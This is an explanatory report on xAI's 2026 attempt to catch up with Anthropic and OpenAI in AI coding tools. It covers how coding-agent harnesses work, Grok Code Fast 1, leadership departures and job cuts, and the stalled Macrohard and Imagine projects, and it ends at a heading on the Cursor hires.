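# xAI's push to catch up in AI coding and its hires from Cursor

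## AI coding tools and xAI's position before March 2026

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 together with 11 researchers. Its best-known product is Grok, a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026. During that year xAI tried to catch up with two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, in the use of language models to write software. It hired two product leaders from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, and SpaceX later bought Cursor outright for $60 billion in stock.

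xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, it changed its name again to SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### How a coding agent fixes a bug

A language model by itself only produces text. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a codebase, the files that make up a piece of software. The model repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs commands until a programming task is done. The harness is the software around the model that runs those commands and returns the results.

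Suppose a developer tells Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that customers with a plus sign in their email address cannot log in, and asks for a fix. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex's harness puts this request at the end of a much longer prompt, after standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a note on which folders it may write to, and the name of the current folder. The model then either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run something, such as a search through the files.

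For example, the model might first request a search for the word "login". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The results include a file that checks email addresses, which the model requests to read. The file contains a rule that allows letters, digits, dots and hyphens but not plus signs. The model requests an edit to that line, then a run of the project's tests (small programs that check whether the software still does what it should). One test fails because another file holds a second copy of the old rule. The harness adds the error message to the prompt, the model requests a second edit, and the harness reruns the tests, which pass. The model then writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call, which ends the loop. The developer receives two changed files and a sentence or two describing the changes.

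Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly the same sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", and groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Verification is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot, because an agent can run the tests and try again instead of leaving the developer to find out whether a suggested fix works.

This rereading is expensive because Codex sends the full history of the conversation with every call to the model, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Providers charge for this text by the token, a unit that is often only part of a word. Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long, both Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early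 in the conversation may get lost. Caching reduces the cost by letting the provider reuse its earlier computation for the start of a prompt, if that part is exactly the same as before. Bolin mentions a bug that prevented this reuse by making Codex list its tools in an inconsistent order.

### The model, the harness and the data

In the login example, the model recognised the faulty rule. A weaker model might have read the same file and missed the problem. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model reasons at each step and the harness handles the rest, from running commands to managing permissions.

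It is harder to determine how much a good harness adds. The companies that build harnesses clearly think they add a lot. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor spends weeks fitting its harness to the strengths and quirks of each new model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large effect when the context window was only 20,480 tokens. With the same model, a harness that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent stalled or repeated itself raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. But that window is very small by current standards, and the modified harness was particularly suited to working within a small window.

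Under more ordinary conditions, the harness mostly has a smaller effect on scores. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as running the test again. But one harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *Beyond the Model* (2026), which covers ten models and three kinds of task, also reports uneven effects, though it treats the harness as more important overall.

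The choice of harness can affect token use much more than success rate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, the choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model for 2.7%. Most of the rest came from the tasks themselves and from chance or interactions, and the model's share would presumably have been larger if the test had included a much weaker model. Yet one of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, with a 65-fold difference in input tokens.

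So a company with a weak model should not count on a better harness to close the gap on benchmarks, though the harness might well halve its customers' bills. Benchmarks also leave out much of what programmers notice in daily use, such as how long they wait and how often they have to step in.

Public code shows a model what finished programs look like, but it contains much less about the vague requests, wrong first attempts and corrections that came before them. A company whose coding tool programmers use all day can see some of these. Cursor, for example, tracks a "Keep Rate", which measures how much of the agent's code users retain, according to ZenML's *Engineering and Optimizing an Agent Harness for Production AI Coding Assistants* (2026). Cursor also tests changes to its harness on live users and compares the results. A laboratory without a popular coding product has to get such information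 from somebody else or pay people to produce it.

### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Anthropic first released Claude Code in late February 2025. According to Every's *OpenAI has some catching up to do*, other companies were then putting agents in a sidebar of the code editor, while Claude Code ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. OpenAI followed with a terminal version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May.

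Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started Cursor, formally named Anysphere, in 2022. Its product was a code editor with built-in AI, and it later added an agent. Users could choose among models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so Cursor was buying from firms it competed with. By March 2026, investors had valued it at $29.3 billion and 67% of the Fortune 500 used it, as Garfinkle reported in *The rise and uncertain future of $29 billion AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

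Revenue from AI coding tools grew quickly. Most of the published figures are annualised, meaning they scale a recent period up to a full year, so they show the current pace of sales rather than the past twelve months' revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $14 billion. Claude Code brought in more than $2.5 billion of that, or nearly a fifth. The Claude Code figure had more than doubled since the start of the year, and businesses accounted for over half of it. Coding's true share of Anthropic's revenue was probably higher, since other companies that make coding tools also pay Anthropic for its models. By early March Anthropic's total had reached $19 billion, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026).

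Cursor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at about the same time. It had doubled in three months, and 60% of it came from corporate buyers, according to *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg source. Silicon Canals cites an estimate of $100 million for January 2025.

OpenAI told Kahn that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before its new coding model came out in early February, but didn't give a revenue figure. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex, also told Kahn that very little in the agent was specific to coding. It could write code to work through a spreadsheet or build a financial model, so OpenAI wanted to sell it to office workers too. Anthropic was making a similar bet with a product called Cowork. A lead in coding was therefore valuable beyond the market for programming tools.

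In February 2026, software engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code themselves, Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged to staff that even OpenAI had been playing catch-up in coding (Quartz, 2026).

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI had entered this market on 28 August 2025 with a model called Grok Code Fast 1. The aim was speed and low cost. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the announcement of the model, the company argued that the powerful models of the day felt frustratingly slow inside an agent, where a programmer waits through one round of reasoning and tool calls after another. Its engineers built the new model from scratch on a new architecture. They trained it first on a body of text rich in programming material, then on examples that reflected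 real pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase that other programmers review before accepting them).

The model was fast by xAI's own measurements, which Notebookcheck reported as 160 tokens per second, against about 92 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It was also cheap, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Input served from xAI's cache cost only $0.02 per million tokens, and this price matters most because an agent keeps resending the same text. xAI reported that more than 90% of input in its partners' tools regularly came from the cache. At exactly 90%, the average input price is just under four cents per million tokens.

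The main quality figure xAI reported for Grok Code Fast 1 was a score of 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which an agent must fix real problems in public software projects. xAI obtained that score with its own internal harness. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that scores on such benchmarks reflect both the model's ability and the harness's design, so 70.8% is not strictly comparable with another company's figure from a different set-up. The harness studies suggest the distortion is usually a few points and occasionally much more. xAI itself wrote that such benchmarks miss much of what using an agent is like, and that it had also relied on experienced developers' ratings.

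The press treated the release more as a market entry than a breakthrough. Reuters' *xAI Releases Agentic Coding Model* (2025) called it xAI's entry into a key area for AI companies, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases agentic coding model* (2025) noted that the market was getting crowded. The warmest comments were in xAI's own announcement, where Mario Rodriguez, chief product officer of GitHub, a launch partner, praised the model's speed and quality in early testing. A developer who had built a game prototype with it in less than a day wrote that it worked best on smaller, focused tasks and did much worse when given one huge request. That is one person's experience, but it fits the model's design as a quick assistant for a programmer who stays closely involved. The agents that were about to make the most money were taking on longer jobs.

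xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 free for a limited time through seven partners, including GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Cursor, and sold direct access to developers who wanted to build on it. Its own terminal agent, Grok Build, did not come out until May 2026, so in the months before that xAI mostly supplied the model while another company supplied the coding tool and dealt with the user. xAI worked closely with its partners during training, and it released new versions in response to comments during a quiet test release under the codename "sonic". Still, it saw less of how programmers worked than Anthropic did through Claude Code or Cursor did through its editor.

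### xAI under SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk presented the merger as a step towards data centres in orbit. Nolan noted in *X-odus* (2026) that sceptics saw a more immediate use for it, since xAI needed enormous sums for chips and electricity and SpaceX could help to pay. In 2025 xAI had made an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, including revenue from the social network X, which it had owned since March 2025. Claude Code's annualised revenue alone was not very far below xAI's entire revenue.

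On 11 February, after half of xAI's 12 founders had left, Musk told staff that the company would now have four main teams. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as Grok's chatbot and voice product, Coding, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of a whole software company. Macrohard, which soon ran into trouble, was also competing with Codex and Claude Code.

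## What Musk said about Grok's coding in March 2026, and the reasons given for the lag

### 11 to 13 March

On 11 March 2026, four weeks after making coding one of xAI's four main teams, Musk spoke at the Abundance Summit, where the host, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, asked him whether Grok was already improving itself. The question bears on coding because a language model helps build its successor largely by writing and testing software. Musk replied that people were gradually dropping out of the process, and that it might run without them by the end of the year, or in 2027 at the latest. He praised the new Grok 4.20 as the best model at predicting things, then said, "We're currently behind on coding."

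Musk said he was late because he had just been in "a giant, sort of all hands on coding", going through what xAI had to do to "catch up and exceed our competitors". He added, "I feel we should probably get there by the middle of this year." The quotes are from the machine-made transcript of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), the podcast version of the interview.

The meeting is therefore known from Musk's own remark. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up* quotes the same remark from Business Insider and includes no account from anyone else who was there. An all-hands is normally a meeting of a company's whole staff, though Musk's "sort of" leaves it unclear who attended.

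Press versions of the remark differ slightly from the transcript. Business Insider quotes Musk as saying "Grok is currently behind in coding" and leaves out the words "catch up and". The Information matches the transcript on both points, but it writes that Musk "expects" xAI to pass its competitors by mid-year, which is firmer than his own words, "I feel we should probably".

Musk named no competitor in that answer. He set a target of passing "our competitors" but never said on what measure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* added the names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* attributes the comparison with Claude Code and Codex to xAI staff who had talked to the Financial Times. Those were the obvious products to compare Grok with, so the additions are fair as background.

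On Thursday 12 March, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up". He added that Tesla had gone through something similar, but he did not mention coding. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) gives that date for the post, while Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026), published on Friday 13 March, dates it to that day. Also on 12 March, the co-founder Guodong Zhang announced that he had left, and news came out that xAI was hiring Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor.

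On Friday the Financial Times reported that Musk had ordered new job cuts out of frustration with the coding product, after managers from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI's staff. The same day, Musk apologised on X to good candidates xAI had turned down over the years and said he would contact the promising ones again, according to The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026).

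The Financial Times and the outlets that followed it, rather than Musk, linked his "not built right" post to Grok's weakness in coding. The connection is reasonable, since Musk had attended a large meeting about coding the day before he wrote the post. But he did not say in any of these remarks why Grok had fallen behind.

Zihang Dai, an xAI co-founder who left that same week, had already publicly acknowledged that the company was behind in coding, according to Digital Today's Hwang. Hwang also relays a report that Musk had criticised the coding team at a town hall in February.

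### Two earlier forecasts

Musk had sounded much more confident in public in February. At the all-hands meeting of 11 February, which xAI posted on X, he said he expected Grok's coding model to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", or between mid-April and mid-May. According to the transcript, published as *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), he based this on image and video generation, where he said xAI had gone from almost nothing to first place in six months. "We're going to do the same thing with coding", he told the staff. A colleague made a similar argument about voice, where xAI had started well after OpenAI and, by his account, overtaken it within six months.

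The analogy is weaker than it sounds because programmers don't write software in X. xAI could reach a huge audience with its image generator at once by building it into X, where users only had to press on a picture to edit it. For coding, xAI had to win programmers away from tools they already used, while the companies behind those tools kept learning from their users.

Musk made the second forecast about a week later, in a reply to another user on X. Two accounts of that post are reasonably credible, though neither comes from an established news organisation. Aigazine's Mordi quotes Musk as predicting that Grok would be "close to Claude by April, roughly equal by May", and potentially ahead by June. Replicant Report's *Capability Convergence* (2026), dated 22 February, gives the same three months. Both link the last step to Colossus 2, xAI's newest supercomputer, reaching full capacity,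 and both mention Musk's prediction that the leading coding models would become as hard to tell apart as perfect self-driving cars. Mordi's summary carelessly changes "close" in April to "parity", but the two accounts agree enough that Musk very probably did post the forecast, and this time he did name Claude.

The March deadline nearly matched the one in the X post, since "ahead by June" and "by the middle of this year" are almost the same date, but it was a month or two later than the all-hands deadline from four weeks earlier. Musk was less specific when he answered a claim that xAI was seven months behind the leaders in AI generally. He said it would "catch up this year", as Teslarati reported, and would be far ahead of everyone by 2029.

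Replicant Report treated the monthly steps as an engineering commitment, arguing that a company can schedule a data centre even if it can't schedule a breakthrough. But that reasoning applies to the model only if Grok lacked computing power, and the March audit pointed to a different problem.

In mid-May, when Grok should have been roughly level by the X post's timeline, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, was still urging staff to match Claude's performance and calling this a "near-term goal", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Musk’s xAI unveils first coding agent in bid to rival Anthropic* (2026). On 9 July, the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) quoted Musk calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI". Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that he told Cursor's staff around 15 August that xAI had "fallen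 behind".

### Why Grok was behind

The most specific explanation, from unnamed staff quoted in the Financial Times on 13 March, is that xAI trained Grok on poor data. Later accounts of that article differ on how important this was. Hwang calls data quality a key reason that Grok trailed Claude Code and Codex, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* calls it one of the causes. Tangermann says staff had grown worried about it. Hwang and Il Sole 24 Ore both say that the managers sent in from SpaceX and Tesla paid particular attention to training data, so the concern was evidently not limited to a few unhappy employees.

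None of these accounts explains what was wrong with the data. xAI might have had too little good code, badly chosen examples, or too few records of programmers correcting an agent as it worked. The last possibility would fit with xAI having sold Grok Code Fast 1 mostly through other companies' tools.

An xAI employee's remarks at the February all-hands give the data explanation some support. The employee, introduced as Diego, said that high-quality training data and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) would be among the main bottlenecks of the coming year. xAI was hiring people to supply both, and he listed experts in medicine, finance and law, as well as voice actors and video editors. He didn't mention programmers, though Musk then spoke of recruiting experts in every field, including engineering.

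But a member of the coding team told the same meeting that the main limit was probably computing power and energy. Another offered recruits the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips "to train the best coding model in the world". So in February xAI's coding team was suggesting that more chips would solve its problem, and a month later outside managers were going through its data. Limited computing power and weak data could both have been holding Grok back. But if the data was as weak as staff told the Financial Times, Colossus 2 alone could not have fixed the problem.

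A late start is the easiest explanation to check because it rests on release dates. Grok Build, released in May 2026, was xAI's first coding agent, and The Star called it the company's "initial push into professional coding". Channel Dive pointed out that Claude Code and Codex had both been out for more than a year by then. Claude Code had come out nearly 15 months before Grok Build. xAI had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, sooner, about six months after Claude Code.

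Musk told the February meeting that xAI was only two and a half years old, "basically a toddler", while its competitors were five, ten or even twenty years old and had started with larger teams and more money. He said this to show how much xAI had achieved, not to excuse its coding. It would be a weak excuse, because Cursor, a start-up founded by students, was only about a year older than xAI, and Claude Code had been on sale for barely a year when Musk spoke. xAI seems to have lagged because it was late to take coding agents seriously. The engineer who presented the coding work in February said that he had only recently become convinced that coding models were any good. He then announced that coding would become one of the company's highest priorities.

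The late start probably also explains part of the data problem, since xAI had no coding agent of its own with which to collect data on how programmers work.

Staff also blamed the upheaval at xAI for the lag. According to The Sun Daily, they told the Financial Times that it was damaging morale and keeping the company from reaching its potential. They also said researchers were leaving because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands or because competitors had offered them more. At the February all-hands, a presenter had cheerfully described working at xAI as "a grind".

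By mid-March, nine of Musk's 11 xAI co-founders and about a dozen senior engineers had left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. (Electrek's headline figure is ten, but it lists nine names.) In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and had left since SpaceX bought the company in February. Some were dismissed and others chose to leave. Devendra Chaplot, who had joined only in March, was gone by mid-May, according to The Star. So was Beibin Li, who had led post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model carries out instructions.

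Losing that many experienced people must have slowed the work. The departures are a less convincing explanation for why Grok fell behind in the first place, because most of them came in 2026, when it was already behind. Grok's weak results also contributed to the departures. Electrek reports that the co-founder Jimmy Ba resigned in February amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, and Musk's anger about coding set off the March dismissals. Musk's own explanation for the departures is that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones.

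Musk's remaining statement, that xAI was "not built right", explains very little because he did not say whether he meant the staff, the organisation, the data or the software. The comparison with Tesla suggests a young company making a normal second attempt. But a month earlier he had told the same staff that xAI was moving faster than any other company and that "No one's even close."

Electrek was suspicious that Musk announced xAI needed rebuilding only after Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in it on 28 January and SpaceX had bought it days later. Electrek asked whether SpaceX's investors and Tesla's board had known that xAI needed rebuilding when they agreed to the deals. That is a serious question about disclosure, but the answer would not explain much about why Grok was weak at code. Musk's post is also better evidence of how bad he thought things were than of what had gone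 wrong.

### What Musk's own engineers used

Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026), published on 22 April, reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff were also writing code with alternatives such as Anthropic's Claude. At the same time, xAI was trying to persuade other businesses to use Grok for coding.

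Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and "some" and "certain" could mean a handful of people or several teams. xAI's presenters had given a different account at the February all-hands. One said engineers ran the Grok coding model for hours at a time to check complicated changes to xAI's training system. Another said his team used xAI's models every day and called them a "tremendous productivity boost". Bloomberg's report and the presenters' accounts can both be true, since an engineer may use Grok for one job and Claude for another.

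Still, employees' choice of a competitor's product is significant evidence, because they know their own company's product well and would normally be inclined to favour it. The choice also hurt xAI. The company could observe its own engineers more closely than any other programmers, but Grok's developers learned nothing from the tasks those engineers gave to Claude.

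## The job cuts and the stalled Macrohard and Imagine projects

Musk first responded to the lag in coding by sending in managers from his other companies. The Financial Times reported on 13 March that these "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI and dismissed people whose work they judged inadequate. Il Sole 24 Ore says they evaluated the technical teams, and The Next Web says their task was to identify underperformers. Neither account gives the criteria or explains how these managers judged research on language models. Some of them may have been well qualified, since Tesla trains its own AI for driving.

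There is no published figure for the March dismissals. Babu writes in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* that the auditors let go of "several employees", while Futurism calls the same event "a round of sweeping layoffs". The closest figure is from three weeks later, when Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* reported that xAI had cut dozens of employees from the Imagine and Macrohard teams since February. That figure covers about two months and does not include the coding team, so it does not show how many people lost their jobs over Grok's coding.

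Musk's complaints went beyond coding. Fortune (2026) cited a report in February that he was frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbot characters that people had used less than the company expected. Insiders told Business Insider that he was unhappy with progress on Imagine and Macrohard. So the dismissals were probably part of a wider clear-out, with the coding product as the most urgent reason for it.

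xAI was hiring at the same time. Its recruiters went back to candidates the company had rejected, often with better pay than before, as Babu reports. By late March it had added nearly a dozen people, according to Particle.news' *xAI’s Last Original Cofounder Leaves as Musk Rebuilds Under SpaceX*.

### Guodong Zhang and Zihang Dai

Business Insider lists Guodong Zhang as the leader of both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, though most reports describe him as the head of Imagine. His role at Grok Code may explain why he took the blame for a coding product. Shortly before he was blamed, reorganisations had also given him duties once held by two other co-founders, Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu, who both left in February, according to Particle.news' *Two xAI Co-Founders Leave Within 48 Hours*.

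Babu, citing two people the Financial Times spoke to, reports that Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after he took the blame for problems with the coding product and Musk relieved him of his main duties. Bloomberg reported that Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with Zhang, also left that week.

Much less is known about Zihang Dai, who had worked on Grok Code and left a few days before Zhang. Babu's headline says Musk "ousts" founders, but the article says only that Dai reportedly left. The timing and his public admission that xAI was behind in coding make a dismissal plausible.

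### Counting the co-founders

Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, and most of the conflicting figures come from mixing counts that include him with counts that don't. In February, "half" of the founders had left, meaning six of 12, with Musk among those who remained. In mid-March, Babu wrote that only two were left of the "12 co-founders who helped Musk" start the company, which would make 13 founders including him. Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly counts nine of 11 gone, excluding Musk. *xAI Loses 7 of 11 Co-Founders as Macrohard Coding Project Stalls* reports in its text that only two of the 11 remained, which contradicts the seven departures in its title.

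Those two were Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving, and Nordeen left on Friday 27 March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). That left Musk as the only founder still at xAI. Three of his 11 co-founders had left before 2026, and the other eight left in under three months.

| Co-founder | Exit in 2026 | Work at xAI and reported circumstances |
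|---|---|---|
| Greg Yang | January | Stepped down |
| Tony Wu | February | Left after xAI narrowed his role |
| Jimmy Ba | February | Left after xAI narrowed his role |
| Toby Pohlen | Late February | Led the computer use team, then Macrohard for 16 days |
| Zihang Dai | March | Worked on Grok Code |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March | Led Grok Code and Imagine; lost his main duties first |
| Manuel Kroiss | March | Led pretraining, the first stage of training a model; also worked on coding |
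| Ross Nordeen | 27 March | Close deputy to Musk; abruptly lost access to company systems |

Musk suggested that he had forced people out. *xAI Loses 7 of 11 Co-Founders* quotes him as calling the departures "push, not pull" and counts at least nine engineers leaving in a single week of February. Business Insider likewise read one of his posts on X as a hint that he had fired the co-founders. That fits Zhang, and perhaps Nordeen, whose exit surprised some insiders. A former colleague had expected Nordeen to "go down with the ship". But an employer has a reason to prefer this version, since dismissing people is more flattering than losing them. It also conflicts with what staff told the Financial Times about burnout and better offers from competitors. Some people were probably forced out and others probably chose to leave, but for most of the eight it isn't clear which.

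Three of the last four to leave had worked on coding. By the end of March, xAI had therefore lost much of the senior group behind Grok Code, not just the one manager who took the blame.

### Macrohard

Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025. The name was a joke about Microsoft, but he argued seriously that AI should be able to simulate a software company entirely, since such a company makes nothing physical. In practice, xAI was trying to build an AI office worker that could operate a computer. A Business Insider investigation published on 11 March 2026, quoted in Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls as Tesla ramps up a similar AI agent*, found that the project had already passed between several leaders and had been hard to scale up.

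Two of Macrohard's leaders left xAI in February. Pohlen then took over. He was a natural choice because he ran the team that taught Grok to use a computer, but he left the company 16 days later. The published accounts don't say that Musk dismissed any of the three, and they don't explain why Pohlen left so quickly.

xAI also stopped a data project in February that had employed more than 600 outside contractors. According to an internal memo described by Digital Today's Choo, the company had found several defects in the model and needed to change how it collected data. It expected to start again within two to four weeks, but the work was still suspended in the week of 11 March. This was a pause in contract work, separate from the dismissals of xAI's own staff.

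Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes Macrohard's stall to the loss of talent. The memo supports a slightly different explanation, that technical problems stopped the data work. The departures may still explain why a short pause became a long one, because it is hard to redesign data collection without a settled leader.

Reports often slightly overstate how many engineers Macrohard lost. Business Insider found nearly two dozen xAI engineers who named Macrohard as their project on X or LinkedIn. Most of them had left the company or moved to another team, including more than a dozen who departed in the previous month. Briefly's summary instead gives nearly two dozen as the number who left or transferred. The actual count was between 12 and 24, which includes people who still worked at xAI and leaves out anyone who never mentioned Macrohard online.

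In *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, Molla also reports an apparent hiring freeze. Meanwhile, Tesla was expanding a similar project called Digital Optimus, named after its humanoid robot. According to heise's *Macrohard*, xAI told staff that part of Macrohard's work and some of its computing capacity would move to Tesla's Autopilot team, which develops driving software.

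Macrohard relied mainly on screenshots. The model processes a still image of the screen, chooses an action such as a click, and then processes a new image. Tesla's team instead used a continuous video stream, as Tesla's cars do, which lets an agent react while things on the screen are still moving.

On the day the investigation appeared, Musk posted on X that "Macrohard or Digital Optimus is a joint xAI-Tesla project" and part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI. He said Grok would be the "navigator", while a Tesla-built agent would process the last five seconds of screen video and control the mouse and keyboard. A Reuters report described this as the unveiling of a new project, although xAI had been working on Macrohard for months.

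Musk's post is consistent with the investigation. xAI's own version had stalled, Tesla was taking over some of the work, and "joint project" fairly describes the result. Musk may have planned a joint project from the time Tesla disclosed its $2 billion investment in late January. But on 11 February he was still presenting Macrohard to staff as one of xAI's four main teams, so the partnership may instead have been a way to rescue the stalled project. Either way, reports that the project was dead were overstated.

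The new design might be cheaper. Choo reports that Digital Optimus would run on Tesla's AI4 chip, which costs about $650, and use xAI's expensive Nvidia servers only sparingly. Tesla also hoped to use computing power from parked cars. The target for the project was around September or October 2026.

The most visible result came on 2 December, when xAI broadcast an agent called Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV. According to *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (henry, 2026), the agent grew out of Digital Optimus and kept the division of labour Musk had described in March. A small, fast network turned recent video into mouse and keyboard actions, and a larger Grok model handled tactics and planning. The agent played on the "Hard" setting in a group with three people and finished a quest objective.

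Some viewers doubted that an AI was playing the game. The broadcast displayed each key press and mouse movement, but a person or an ordinary script could have sent those commands. Some Korean viewers thought they saw a human briefly take over. Musk had warned that the broadcast might be embarrassing.

Even if the demonstration was entirely genuine, playing a game falls far short of simulating a software company. It also has little to do with Grok's weakness at coding, because fast reactions to moving images are of little use in writing code.

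### Grok Imagine

Imagine had begun to lose people before the reorganisation. Patel, an engineer who played a key part in building its video tool, announced in January that he had left after nine months. Storyboard18's *Ex-Nvidia engineer exits Elon Musk's xAI nine months after building Grok Imagine* (2026) reports that his team had about three months to build a competitive video model from scratch, and that Musk personally reviewed its work. Patel wrote warmly about his colleagues' support, and his departure seems to have been an ordinary resignation.

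In February Musk was still citing Imagine as the example for the coding team to follow, which is hard to reconcile with the private frustration that insiders described. xAI had restricted image generation on X after Grok produced explicit images of real people without their consent, according to Particle.news. That may explain Musk's frustration, but none of the insiders' published remarks link it to those images.

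xAI then cut parts of the Imagine team, and Zhang left in March. How the "dozens" of cuts were divided between Imagine and Macrohard is not public. Imagine itself stayed open to users, and there was no reported pause or transfer to Tesla like the one at Macrohard.

xAI made a much larger cut in November. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that xAI had laid off around 60 people, most of the Imagine team, within a week. This is the clearest figure for any of the 2026 cuts, though it too comes from unnamed sources. A few employees stayed to keep the product running, according to TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, and users could still generate images and video.

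TMTPost also reports that xAI was moving resources to its coding tools and to Grok Bot. Grok Bot, which xAI had released for early testing on 11 August, is a set of agents that each have their own computer in the cloud. Sina's *Grok Bot数字同事上线* (2026) describes them as digital colleagues that can work around the clock. Grok Bot is closer than Groktimus to the AI office worker xAI had wanted from Macrohard.

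Musk made the March cuts at Imagine to replace people he thought had performed badly, but by November xAI was giving up most of the team to concentrate on other products. Between February and November, the company went from four priorities to two, and coding remained one of them.

### Whether the upheaval helped

Musk's general argument for reorganising was about speed. He told staff in February, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader", Bloomberg Law reported. On this view, a company that is behind should care more about how quickly it improves than about its present position, and people who slow it down harm it even if they are talented.

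Musk's best evidence is Tesla. In 2008 he ousted Martin Eberhard, a co-founder and former chief executive, and another co-founder left soon after. Tesla later became the world's most valuable car company. An engineer who worked there around the time it went public in 2010 told Business Insider that Musk came by people's desks every week, asked them to explain their work, and dismissed those who failed to convince him. The audit at xAI looks like the same method, except that Musk had managers do much of the questioning.

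But Tesla had few competitors in electric cars at the time, while xAI had several strong ones that were eager to hire the people it lost. Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, doubted that an AI company could withstand this kind of turnover. Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, said that the AI talent at the top was probably the most valuable part of xAI, and that companies usually try to keep such people before going public, as SpaceX was preparing to do. Neither man worked at xAI, so these are judgements about the strategy rather than evidence of its effects.

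xAI's staff were closer to the work, and they told the Financial Times that the upheaval itself was holding the company back. Macrohard is the strongest example for their side: it lost three leaders in about a month while its data project sat idle. For coding the evidence is weaker. Grok was already behind when the audit began, so keeping the same team was no guarantee of catching up, and new managers would have needed more than a few months to fix poor training data.

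The cuts did not produce the quick recovery Musk had forecast. In mid-August, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, he addressed its staff for the first time. According to five unnamed insiders cited in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), he presented the new employees as his way of catching up and complained that he wasn't used to losing. By then he was relying on a team built outside xAI, whose first two members had arrived in the same week as the March dismissals.

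## The two hires from Cursor

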